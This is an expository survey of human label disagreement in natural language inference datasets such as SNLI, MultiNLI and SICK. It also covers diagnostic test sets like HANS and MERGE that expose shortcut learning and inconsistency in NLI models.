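Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs to see how often five votes give a misleading label. All the pairs in their dataset, ChaosNLI, came from the development sets, and only three of each pair's five original votes were for the gold label.

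Careless work could easily be mistaken for disagreement, so Nie and colleagues first tested applicants on pairs with an obvious answer, one that more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 people had agreed on. About 40% of applicants failed. The researchers also mixed more of these pairs into the real work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

The new majority differed from the gold label in 25% of the disputed SNLI pairs and 32% of the disputed MultiNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets of about 10,000 pairs each. The full-set percentages are minimums, because the label might also change for some pairs with four or five matching votes. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five voters had been unanimous. Mean entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the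 disputed SNLI pairs.

One premise describes a woman "sitting on a bench wearing headphones", and the hypothesis is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the original five voters chose entailment and two chose neutral. Of the 100 new workers, 93 chose neutral. If only 7% of readers favour entailment and the author intended the hypothesis to be entailed, at least two of the other four voters will also choose entailment about 3% of the time. A set of 10,000 pairs is bound to contain such accidents, and a study of three-to-two splits will include many of them. The two groups of workers may also have had different standards for "definitely correct".

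Even 100 votes don't always settle the label. Nie and colleagues had another group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each dataset, and its majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. The vote on some pairs is close to a tie. When the premise described a person gliding under a huge parachute and the hypothesis said the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", 50 workers chose entailment, which is the gold label, and 50 chose neutral. When readers are evenly split between two labels, the author's label becomes the gold label 69% of the time, because the author's own vote counts too.

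### Whether disagreement has a repeatable shape

Vote counts show how many people chose each label, but not whether the minority read the pair differently or were guessing. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tried to distinguish the two. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and showed each pair to 50 people. Instead of choosing a label, the raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle for hypotheses that the premise leaves open. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

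The ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve if the pair has one right answer and raters miss it by random amounts, but two humps if it has two readings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both shapes to most of the ratings for each pair and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. A cluster that arose by chance in the fitted ratings would be unlikely to reappear in those ten.

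One curve was enough for most pairs. About 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight, and including it generally helped to predict the ratings set aside. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and about whether what a person "confesses" must be true. Collecting more votes on such a pair would measure the two groups of ratings more precisely but would not resolve the disagreement. The researchers mixed five sources and balanced the sample across labels, so the 20% is not an estimate for SNLI or any other single dataset.

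Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters differ only because an isolated sentence forces them to imagine the missing context, and found that disagreement rose when raters saw more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Some people judged only the two words, others the two sentences, and others the new sentence against the whole original paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Most people who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" thought that one neither implied nor ruled out the other. Those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal split into a large group whose ratings were near contradiction and a smaller one whose ratings were near neutral.

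Pavlick and Kwiatkowski called this part exploratory, because a paragraph takes more effort to read and tired raters make more random errors. Their measure of separate clusters, which is less sensitive to random errors, also rose from words to sentences but hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs (0.21 and 0.22). So the extra text did not increase agreement, but the evidence that it reduced agreement is weaker than the variances suggest. The mixed effect of photographs on agreement, when the same people judged captions and photos, is consistent with this.

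### How likely is a neutral hypothesis?

Even when people agree completely about a pair, the three labels can be too coarse. The hypotheses about the guitarist's watch and bear costume are both neutral, but the watch is more likely. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to use a slider to rate the probability that each hypothesis was true given its premise. They collected two or three ratings for each of 61,597 SNLI pairs and published the averages as a dataset called UNLI. The slider allowed finer distinctions near 0% and 100%, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than about the difference between 50% and 51%.

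For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", SNLI has five neutral hypotheses, which received these ratings:

| Hypothesis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

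Across the training data, the average rating was 93% for entailments, 43% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions. Some labels fit the ratings badly. In SNLI, "The wrestler in blue is undefeated" is labelled a contradiction of a premise in which a wrestler in red cries and one in blue celebrates, but raters gave it 50%. "The kid is playing in a baseball game" is labelled an entailment of a premise in which a boy hits a ball with a bat, but raters gave it 78%.

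Chen and colleagues trained a BERT network to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the published averages at 0.63, or 0.66 when it was first trained on the rest of SNLI. A fresh set of human ratings correlated with the same averages at 0.70, so the network came close to human performance by this measure. A version given only the hypothesis reached 0.41, which means that a hypothesis's wording helps predict its probability as well as its label. In one crude mistake, the network gave a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast, apparently because race cars usually go fast.

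An average does not show whether the raters agreed. It is 50% if everyone thinks a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, but also if half the raters are certain it is true and the other half are certain it is false. Chen and colleagues released only the averages, so users of UNLI cannot tell these cases apart. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) made this complaint in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*. They also objected that the UNLI paper does not give the setting that converted slider positions into probabilities, and cited later work in which training on UNLI made models worse at other tasks.

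Their redrawn chart has a bulge of neutral pairs near zero. Nighojkar and colleagues suspected that raters had not known whether to put neutral hypotheses at the bottom of the scale or in the middle. But the raters had been asked to judge probability, and an anthem in a crowded stadium is unlikely given only a man at a microphone, so a low rating follows the instructions. Other ratings are harder to defend. "A man sits on a ledge" received 88% when the premise described a woman doing so, though four of SNLI's five voters had called the pair a contradiction. With so few ratings per pair, one or two people who overlooked the word "man" could have produced that figure.

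### Two senses of "neutral"

Nighojkar and colleagues argued that the neutral label covers two different judgements. In a *true neutral* pair, the reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction. In a *conflicting neutral* pair, there are strong reasons for both. They illustrate the second kind with an SNLI pair about people embracing, where the answer depends on whether the people face the same way. People usually face each other when they embrace, but one could be holding the other from behind. The people who labelled the pair for SNLI were so divided that it has no gold label.

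They knew of no dataset that recorded why annotators had chosen "neutral", so they used the votes as a substitute, treating neutral pairs with high agreement as true neutrals and those with low agreement as conflicting ones. They then trained five small networks to sort SNLI and MultiNLI pairs into four classes, using four different labelling schemes. One scheme followed earlier researchers and put all pairs with low agreement into a "disagreement" class. Each of the other schemes split one of the three ordinary labels into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. Every network scored lowest with the "disagreement" scheme, whether the cut-off for high agreement was 80% or 100% of the votes.

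This is a good argument against a catch-all class, which mixes all three labels, but a much weaker one for two senses of neutral. Splitting entailment or contradiction by agreement also beat the catch-all class, and nobody has proposed two senses of either. A class that networks can easily recognise also need not correspond to a real difference in meaning.

The votes are also an imperfect guide to readers' reasons. Three votes for neutral and two for entailment show that readers disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient, though none had a reason to choose contradiction. With the cut-off at 100%, one accidental click is enough to make a pair conflicting. Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledged that written reasons might be a better basis. They also compared length and readability. Conflicting neutrals in SNLI's training data averaged 111 characters, against 103 for true neutrals, but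 in part of ANLI the conflicting neutrals were shorter, and they called the comparison inconclusive.

### Correcting SICK

Another response to disagreement is to attribute it to faulty annotation and correct the labels. SICK collected ten judgements per pair, five in each direction, which made some of its faults easy to spot. Contradiction should hold in both directions, yet many of SICK's pairs are labelled as contradictions in only one direction.

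In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to label 224 SICK pairs, following detailed guidelines and justifying each answer. Three students judged each direction of a pair. They agreed about 73% of the time, and their labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases. Kalouli and colleagues took the differences as a reason to doubt SICK, because the students were better trained and under less pressure than crowdworkers.

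The students' written reasons also revealed problems with their labelling. One pair, with two sumo wrestlers fighting in the first sentence and a man riding a water toy in the second, was labelled a contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". The researchers considered this an error, since nothing suggests that the sentences describe the same men. They made the same criticism of an SNLI pair about a boy in a field of flowers and a dog in a pool. Under Potts's rule about different photos, however, both pairs are contradictions. The guidelines may have encouraged this reading by asking the students to imagine the first sentence as a caption and to treat it as everything they knew about the picture. Whether a label is an error depends on the convention, which the guidelines left unclear.

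The labels also depended on which sentence was the premise. All 12 students accepted that a sprinting dog is running. When asked whether a running dog is sprinting, three said yes and nine chose neutral. Some of the three explained that the words mean much the same thing in everyday situations.

Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) report the most thorough repair of SICK in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*. They first ran five logic-based programs on the whole corpus. They accepted a label of entailment or contradiction if at least three programs agreed with it, and a neutral label only if all five did. This settled about two thirds of the corpus and left 3,138 pairs for the researchers to label by hand, which took two years. The 4,274 accepted neutral labels are the least secure, because most of the programs answer "neutral" whenever they fail to find a proof. If the original workers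 wrongly labelled a pair neutral and all five programs made the same mistake, the check would have missed it.

To label the rest consistently, the researchers wrote down the premises that annotators usually supply themselves. They told annotators to make the coreference assumption where possible, to ignore differences of tense, and to give an ambiguous word such as "sheet" the meaning that best fits the other sentence. These rules resolved many disputes, but did not settle whether a person cutting a tomato is slicing it, whether a big wave is a huge one, or whether people on a beach are near the sea. Kalouli and colleagues concluded that no guidelines, however specific, would remove all disagreement.

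They therefore let a pair have more than one label. For the pair about people on the beach, the common-sense label is entailment, but the logical label is neutral because lakes have beaches too. The scheme records both sides of the dispute between the PARC linguists and Manning. They allow a range of answers for common sense but expect complete agreement about logic.

That expectation may be too high. According to the 2022 paper, "The man is painting" logically contradicts "The man is drawing", because he cannot paint and draw the same picture at the same time. A stricter logician might call the pair neutral, because the man could have a brush in one hand and a pencil in the other. Annotators told to be logical still have to decide which possibilities to consider.

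### Separating mistakes from real differences

Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that much disagreement between labellers is useful information. She called it *human label variation*, meaning that people give the same pair different labels for valid reasons. If a third of careful readers think a hypothesis follows, a dataset that records only "neutral" loses real information about the sentences. But people also misread and misclick, so a dataset that keeps every vote also keeps those mistakes.

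*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) tried to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 disputed MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, giving each pair one or more labels and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 combinations of a label and a reason, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

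In one pair, the premise says that the price for newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment, apparently after misreading the amount, and another had chosen contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents. Both withdrew their labels. The two who had chosen neutral, because the premise gives no maximum price, kept theirs, so neutral was the only one of the three labels left.

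By this test, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) contained at least one error. After annotators withdrew the labels they no longer believed, the average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much variation remained. These figures don't describe MultiNLI as a whole, because every pair came from a collection of disputed ones.

A weakness of the test is that the amount of variation it counts as valid depends on who judges the reasons. In the preprint example, two of the other annotators endorsed the reason for contradiction that its own writer had rejected, so it could have been a mistake or a legitimate reading. Weber-Genzel and colleagues followed the writer. But annotators saw one another's reasons in the second round, so some may have been persuaded by a better argument, and others may have stuck to a bad one. A stricter rule, which kept a reason only if at least two of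 the other three annotators accepted it, reduced the average to 1.28 labels per pair.

A rare label can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank all the labels by how likely each was to be an error. They scored each ranking by *average precision*, which is higher when the errors are nearer the top. Random order scored 14.7%. Ranking by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen a label scored 32.5%, GPT-4 scored 31.3%, and counting approvals by the other three annotators scored 46.5%. The last method had an advantage because those annotators belonged to the same small group whose withdrawals defined the errors.

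Who the annotators are may matter as much as which sentences they read. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to estimate how much of the variation came from the pairs and how much from stable differences between annotators. The pairs mattered more when an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, but nearly all of the systematic variation came from the annotators when it was defined as a label that its own writer later rejected. They also analysed who approved whose reasons. The person judging and the pair contributed about equally, and certain annotators were more likely to accept each other's reasons.

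Chew and colleagues concluded that disagreement in this dataset reflects stable habits of individual annotators more than difficulty that annotators share with the pairs. The first analysis doesn't fit that conclusion well, and four people are too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ. The result does fit Vania and colleagues' suspicion that a change of workers had lowered agreement in their own study.

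### Different reasons for the same label

Matching labels can hide disagreement too. In one VariErr pair, the premise is that "they made little effort, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia", to convert local people or expand their territory. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to do both. All four annotators chose contradiction. One explained only that "they" had not tried to expand, and another took "they" to mean the Jesuits, though the premise seems to be about someone else. The gold label would be the same if all four annotators had misread the pronoun.

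*In the Eye of the Beholder* provides a rough measure of how often people keep the same label but change their reason for it when they judge a caption and then its photo. One researcher compared the explanations by hand, and a second checked 101 of the 850 comparisons and agreed on 89%. When the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to classify, 40% of the comparisons had a new reason. The share would probably be lower for two readings of the same text, because replacing a caption with a photo can be expected to change some reasons, and the comparisons covered only pairs on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted. Even so, a model that gives the majority's label may have reached it in a way that none of the annotators did.

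### Whether models match the spread of answers

An NLI network assigns a probability to each label, but accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest. If 60% of people say neutral and 30% say entailment, a network could in principle assign those same probabilities. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT networks on pairs where the network, the original label and the majority of new raters all agreed, so that they could compare just the spread of answers. The networks' probabilities were far from the distribution of human answers. On SNLI, BERT put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every pair, including some that divided people sharply. On pairs from the RTE challenge, it nearly always spread the probability across labels. Its confidence seemed to reflect its overall performance on a dataset rather than how people would label a particular pair.

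Nie and colleagues measured the mismatch with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If **p** is the distribution of human labels, **q** the model's probabilities and **m** the average of the two, then

JSD = √{½ [KL(**p**‖**m**) + KL(**q**‖**m**)]}, where KL(**p**‖**m**) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. These are average distances from the 100 human labels:

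| Source of the probabilities | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| one third for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| best of nine networks | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| another 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On MultiNLI's disputed pairs, a program that gave all three labels equal probability came closer to the human distribution than any of the networks did. Among the networks, the most accurate were not the closest. Accuracy fell as human agreement fell, from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was worth trying to improve scores on the latter.

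Part of the mismatch may arise because most of SNLI's training pairs have only the author's label. A network that learned perfectly from them would estimate the chance that the author was trying to write an entailed sentence, not the share of readers who would label it entailment. For example, someone asked to write an entailed sentence for a caption about headphones might naturally write "A woman is listening to music", though 93% of readers call it neutral.

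Some evidence suggests that networks learn the habits of a particular project in this way. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sample of 100 SNLI pairs, BERT matched the original labels on 89%, while the majority label from the new raters matched them on only 79%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the raters, because the researchers had to convert their slider positions into labels. In ChaosNLI, both groups of people chose among the same three labels. The network RoBERTa-large matched 67.4% of the old MultiNLI labels, which came from five votes each, and 63.5% of the new ones, which came from 100 votes each by other people. On SNLI, it matched the new labels more often than the old ones, at 78.7% and 74.9%.

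Later researchers trained networks on the label distributions or adjusted the networks' confidence after training. According to Nighojkar and colleagues' review, the best results still fell short of the estimated human level. Others have returned to probabilities. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) describes a model trained on UNLI's ratings and on examples in which a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that this model was evaluated on whether it ranked such cases correctly, not on how much its probability for the same hypothesis changed.

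*In the Eye of the Beholder* tested 13 models, whose probabilities were closer to the distribution of human labels with captions than with photos. Unlike the annotators, the models were generally less certain with photos. A model's uncertainty about a pair was only weakly related to the annotators' uncertainty. But the human distribution is a rough estimate, because with five annotators per pair, one changed answer shifts a label's share by 20 percentage points.

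## Constructed test pairs and consistency checks

A network's accuracy and probabilities do not show how it produced a label. Researchers who suspect a shortcut can build pairs for which the shortcut and correct inference give different answers. A test set of such pairs is called a *diagnostic set*.

Ordinary test sets rarely distinguish a model that makes inferences from one that follows a shortcut. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that fit this rule and 261 that break it. A model that always followed the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs, and the exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the training set. If the test pairs are similar, a model that never learns when the rule fails will lose almost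 no accuracy.

A diagnostic set makes exceptions to the rule common. It also needs pairs on which the rule gives the right answer, or a program that rejected every hypothesis would get a perfect score.

### One word replaced

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether networks trained on SNLI had learned how the meanings of words relate. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, changing "a saxophone" to "an electric guitar" in "The man is holding a saxophone" produces a contradiction, and changing "sad" to "unhappy" in "A little girl is very sad" produces an entailment. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the networks' errors.

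The final set has 8,193 pairs, each checked by three crowdworkers. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test pairs. The networks found the new pairs much harder:

| System | SNLI test | One-word test |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM, which is ESIM with WordNet added | 88.6% | 83.5% |
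| WordNet lookup alone | – | 85.8% |

WordNet is a database of relations between words, for example that champagne is a kind of wine. The lookup program compared only the original word and its replacement, and it beat all the networks.

Contradictions make up 87% of the new set, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. The networks without WordNet probably mistook the near-identical sentences for entailments. ESIM labelled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly, but Glockner and colleagues attribute such scores to word overlap rather than knowledge of synonyms.

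ESIM's accuracy rose with the number of training contradictions that had the two contrasting words on opposite sides. It was 40.2% with no such examples, 70.6% with one to four, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour pairs right and 3.3% of the planet pairs. Models pretrained on large text collections learn many such contrasts before they are trained on any NLI data, so these scores describe the systems of 2018 and probably not current ones.

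The labels also rest on the coreference assumption, since a man can hold a saxophone and a guitar at once. SNLI follows the same convention, so wrong answers from networks trained on it still count as errors, but a model never trained on it might reasonably label the pair neutral.

### The same words, a different meaning

McCoy and colleagues built a larger diagnostic set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A program filled 30 sentence templates to produce 30,000 pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

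The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" can be paired with two hypotheses, "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Under the overlap rule, the premise entails both, but a reader who understands the passive accepts only the first. The second could be neutral, because the doctor may have paid the actor on another occasion, or a contradiction if both sentences describe one payment. This choice doesn't arise in HANS, which uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

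A BERT network trained on MultiNLI accepted both kinds of hypothesis. On passive sentences like these, it got 100% of the entailments right and 0% of the non-entailments, which averages out to the same score as tossing a coin. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 84%. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut, and BERT did badly on all of them:

| Shortcut: accept any hypothesis that is | Pair on which it fails | BERT, hypothesis follows | BERT, hypothesis does not follow |
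|---|---|---|---|
| made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Three older kinds of network, including DAM and ESIM, showed the same imbalance, but people did not. Crowdworkers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, so their errors did not come from a habit of accepting hypotheses that reuse the premise's words. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97%.

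Some later models have improved only partly. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when prompted, got 98.9% of the entailments right but only 42.3% of the non-entailments, compared with BERT's average of 12% on non-entailments. Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its score is weak evidence of how well they would do. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baseline models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailments. Only half of the pairs are entailments, so the models' accuracy was at most about 55%.

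### Small edits to existing pairs

In 2020 researchers began to edit real examples instead of filling templates. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, in which experts make small edits to a test example, usually to change its correct label. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people write *counterfactual revisions* of SNLI premises and hypotheses to fit a different label. Chuanrong Li and colleagues generated contrast sets for SNLI and MultiNLI automatically.

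The caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "The dogs are moving". If an editor changes "running" to "sleeping" in the caption, the same hypothesis becomes a contradiction. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give both pairs the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, review these tests and note that accuracy drops on pairs that resemble training examples but have different labels. Srikanth and Rudinger also used this method in 2022, when they edited premises.

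*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a cruder edit, deleting all the nouns or all the verbs. This table shows how much of their above-chance accuracy two large models kept:

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no nouns | ANLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 26% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 64% | 25% | 58% |

Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MultiNLI pairs, up from 38%, and the researchers corrected its score for that tendency. People could presumably guess some labels from the remaining words too, so the figures do not prove that the models use illegitimate clues. But both models kept about twice as large a share of their scores on MultiNLI as on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model, so MultiNLI's labels seem to depend less than ANLI's on who or what the sentences are about.

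### Odd sentences and missing training examples

Critics of diagnostic sets can object that nobody writes sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced". They can also say that a low score may reflect the training data rather than an inability to reason, since a model has little chance to learn the exceptions to a rule when its training data contains almost none.

To test the point about training, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the networks. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. Earlier work had also found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, but the network had not learned from MultiNLI how that distinction affects inference.

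The objection is partly right, because failing HANS does not show that a type of network is incapable of the inference. But people had read high MultiNLI scores as a sign that trained models had already learned to infer. A model that always labels "The doctor paid the actor" as entailed by "The doctor was paid by the actor" has not learned what the passive means for inference, whatever the cause.

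The retrained networks may also have learned the templates more than the grammar. When McCoy and colleagues left the valid passive pairs out of the extra training data, BERT got 0% of them right, probably because the remaining passives were all non-entailments. They also tested BERT on an outside set of pairs in which both sentences use the same words to compare two things, such as a cat and a dog. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

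The complaint about unnatural sentences is fair for parts of HANS. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" is easily misread as saying that the actors presented the doctors. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. But "The senators mentioned the artist" is an ordinary sentence, and BERT labelled "The artist mentioned the senators" as entailed by it every time.

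### Replacements that should change nothing

Zgreabăn and colleagues designed MERGE to avoid the objection. It replaces a word that occurs in both sentences, such as "girl", with the same new word in both, such as "woman". The label, the word overlap and most of the clues in the hypothesis should stay the same. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57% on the altered SNLI pairs.

Language models proposed the new words. A program kept a word only if it had the same part of speech as the original and was at least as probable in both sentences. The researchers used only problems with 20 or more variants. In a final check by hand, 91% of the sampled SNLI variants and at least 98% of the MultiNLI ones were acceptable.

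The models found individual variants about as easy as the original pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues then used a stricter score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model labels at least a set share of its variants correctly. Most models matched their accuracy on the original pairs only when that share was about 50% or lower, and the researchers concluded that the models generalise poorly.

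The 50% figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because an almost perfectly consistent model can produce it too. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 problems. It labels every variant correctly for 890 of them and no variant correctly for 90. For the other 20, the share of correct variants is spread evenly between none and all. Its accuracy on variants is also 90%. If a problem counts as solved when at least half of its variants are labelled correctly, the model solves 890 + 10 = 900 problems, which matches its original score.

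The drop in score at the strictest thresholds is more informative. The researchers found that it was steep, especially for the two prompted models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also report that when models had labelled the original pair correctly, they labelled 97% of its variants correctly. These findings are compatible because changing one harmless word seldom changes a model's answer, but a mistake becomes likely over many such changes. If the errors fell at random, a set of 20 variants would be free of them only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

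### Whether the parts agree with the whole

Another kind of check compares a model's answers with one another. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, had a language model split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into their smallest claims, which they call *atoms*. They then asked six models to label each whole hypothesis and each atom against the premise. The answers had to obey three rules:

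1. If the whole is an entailment, every atom is an entailment.
2. If the whole is a contradiction, at least one atom is a contradiction.
3. If the whole is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and none is a contradiction.

In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter, dressed in American colours, who are riding a lawn mower down a street. The hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Srikanth and Rudinger label four of its six atoms as follows:

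| Atom | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | entailment |
| There are two people who are men. | contradiction |
| There are people cutting grass. | entailment |
| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | contradiction |

The whole hypothesis is a contradiction because of two of its atoms. A model that calls the whole a contradiction but accepts all the atoms has broken the second rule. One of the labels is doubtful, because people in national colours riding a mower down a street are more likely to be in a parade than cutting grass. This does not affect the test, which checks only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

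| Model | Accuracy | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% |

The most accurate model was not the most consistent. GPT-4o was both right and consistent on about 79% of the pairs (0.885 × 0.896). On roughly another 9%, it gave the gold label for the whole hypothesis, but its answers about the parts were inconsistent with that label.

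Some of these failures come from the test, because the second rule is not strictly valid. Suppose the premise is "One of the two dogs is asleep and the other is awake", and the hypothesis is that the brown dog and the black dog are both asleep. Either dog could be asleep, so each atom is neutral, but the whole hypothesis contradicts the premise. Such cases are probably rare in captions.

Srikanth and Rudinger also examined 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistencies and found several causes besides poor reasoning. Atoms such as "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" are phrased unlike anything in SNLI, and splitting a sentence into atoms can remove the signs that they describe the same people as the premise. SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses that strongly fit their labels, but a single atom may fit its label only weakly.

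The number of atoms depends on how the hypotheses are split. Srikanth and Rudinger got more than three per hypothesis, because they counted "There are two people" as a separate claim. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), which used a different program, found only one atom in 89.2% of SNLI's test hypotheses. With that program, the only atom would nearly always be the hypothesis itself, so the check would have little to compare.

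For a second test, Srikanth and Rudinger used SNLI pairs to which crowdworkers had added a new fact that makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. They grouped examples that depend on the same atom, such as "The people are tall". In one example, the new fact is that the people's long legs step across several logs at once. In another, it is that the people can easily touch the top of a train. All the models got the train example right, but several got the logs example wrong.

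The researchers measured how often a model is right on both or wrong on both of two examples that share an atom. GPT-4o, with 92.6% accuracy, scored 88.7%. But a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would score 0.926² + 0.074² = 86%. High consistency on this measure therefore mostly reflects high accuracy and is weak evidence that a model has learned a fact such as what makes people tall.

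### Simple facts in place of sentences

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier based on atoms, or simple propositions. One program splits the premise and hypothesis into atoms. Another turns each atom into triples of subject, relation and object, using a fixed list of 28 relations. A third step adds general knowledge from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. A small language model then learns to predict the label from these triples, without the original sentences.

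In their example, two young girls play soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the hypothesis is "The children are outdoors". Neither "child" nor "outdoors" appears in the premise's triples. ConceptNet adds that a girl is a child and a park is outdoors, so the label can be entailment. Anyone who doubts the answer can check each triple.

The researchers also trained the same small model on the original sentences:

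| Test set | Triples only | Sentences | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.7% | 91.6% | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 56.5% | 70.4% | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.2% | 57.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 46.3% | 55.3% | 9.0 |

Boufouss and colleagues caution that the SNLI difference is about the size of the variation between training runs. The ANLI differences are much larger, and adding about 600,000 training pairs from other datasets hardly helped. The triples lose information that is often needed to answer ANLI's questions. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" are represented the same way, and "at least three" and "taller than" have no relation of their own. The triples also don't distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

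Losing all of that barely lowers accuracy on SNLI, because its captions rarely contain such expressions. A high SNLI score is therefore little evidence that a model understands them. The 89.7% accuracy also does not show that the classifier reasons from fact to fact. Removing the ConceptNet facts left its accuracy unchanged, and a triple in which a man sleeps can signal the contradiction label as well as the sentence "The man is sleeping" can.

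### Conclusions that are true anyway

SNLI's captions describe unnamed strangers, so a model's training text is unlikely to show whether a hypothesis is true. But when a hypothesis is about real people or places, the training text may contain the answer. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether this affects the labels that LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B give.

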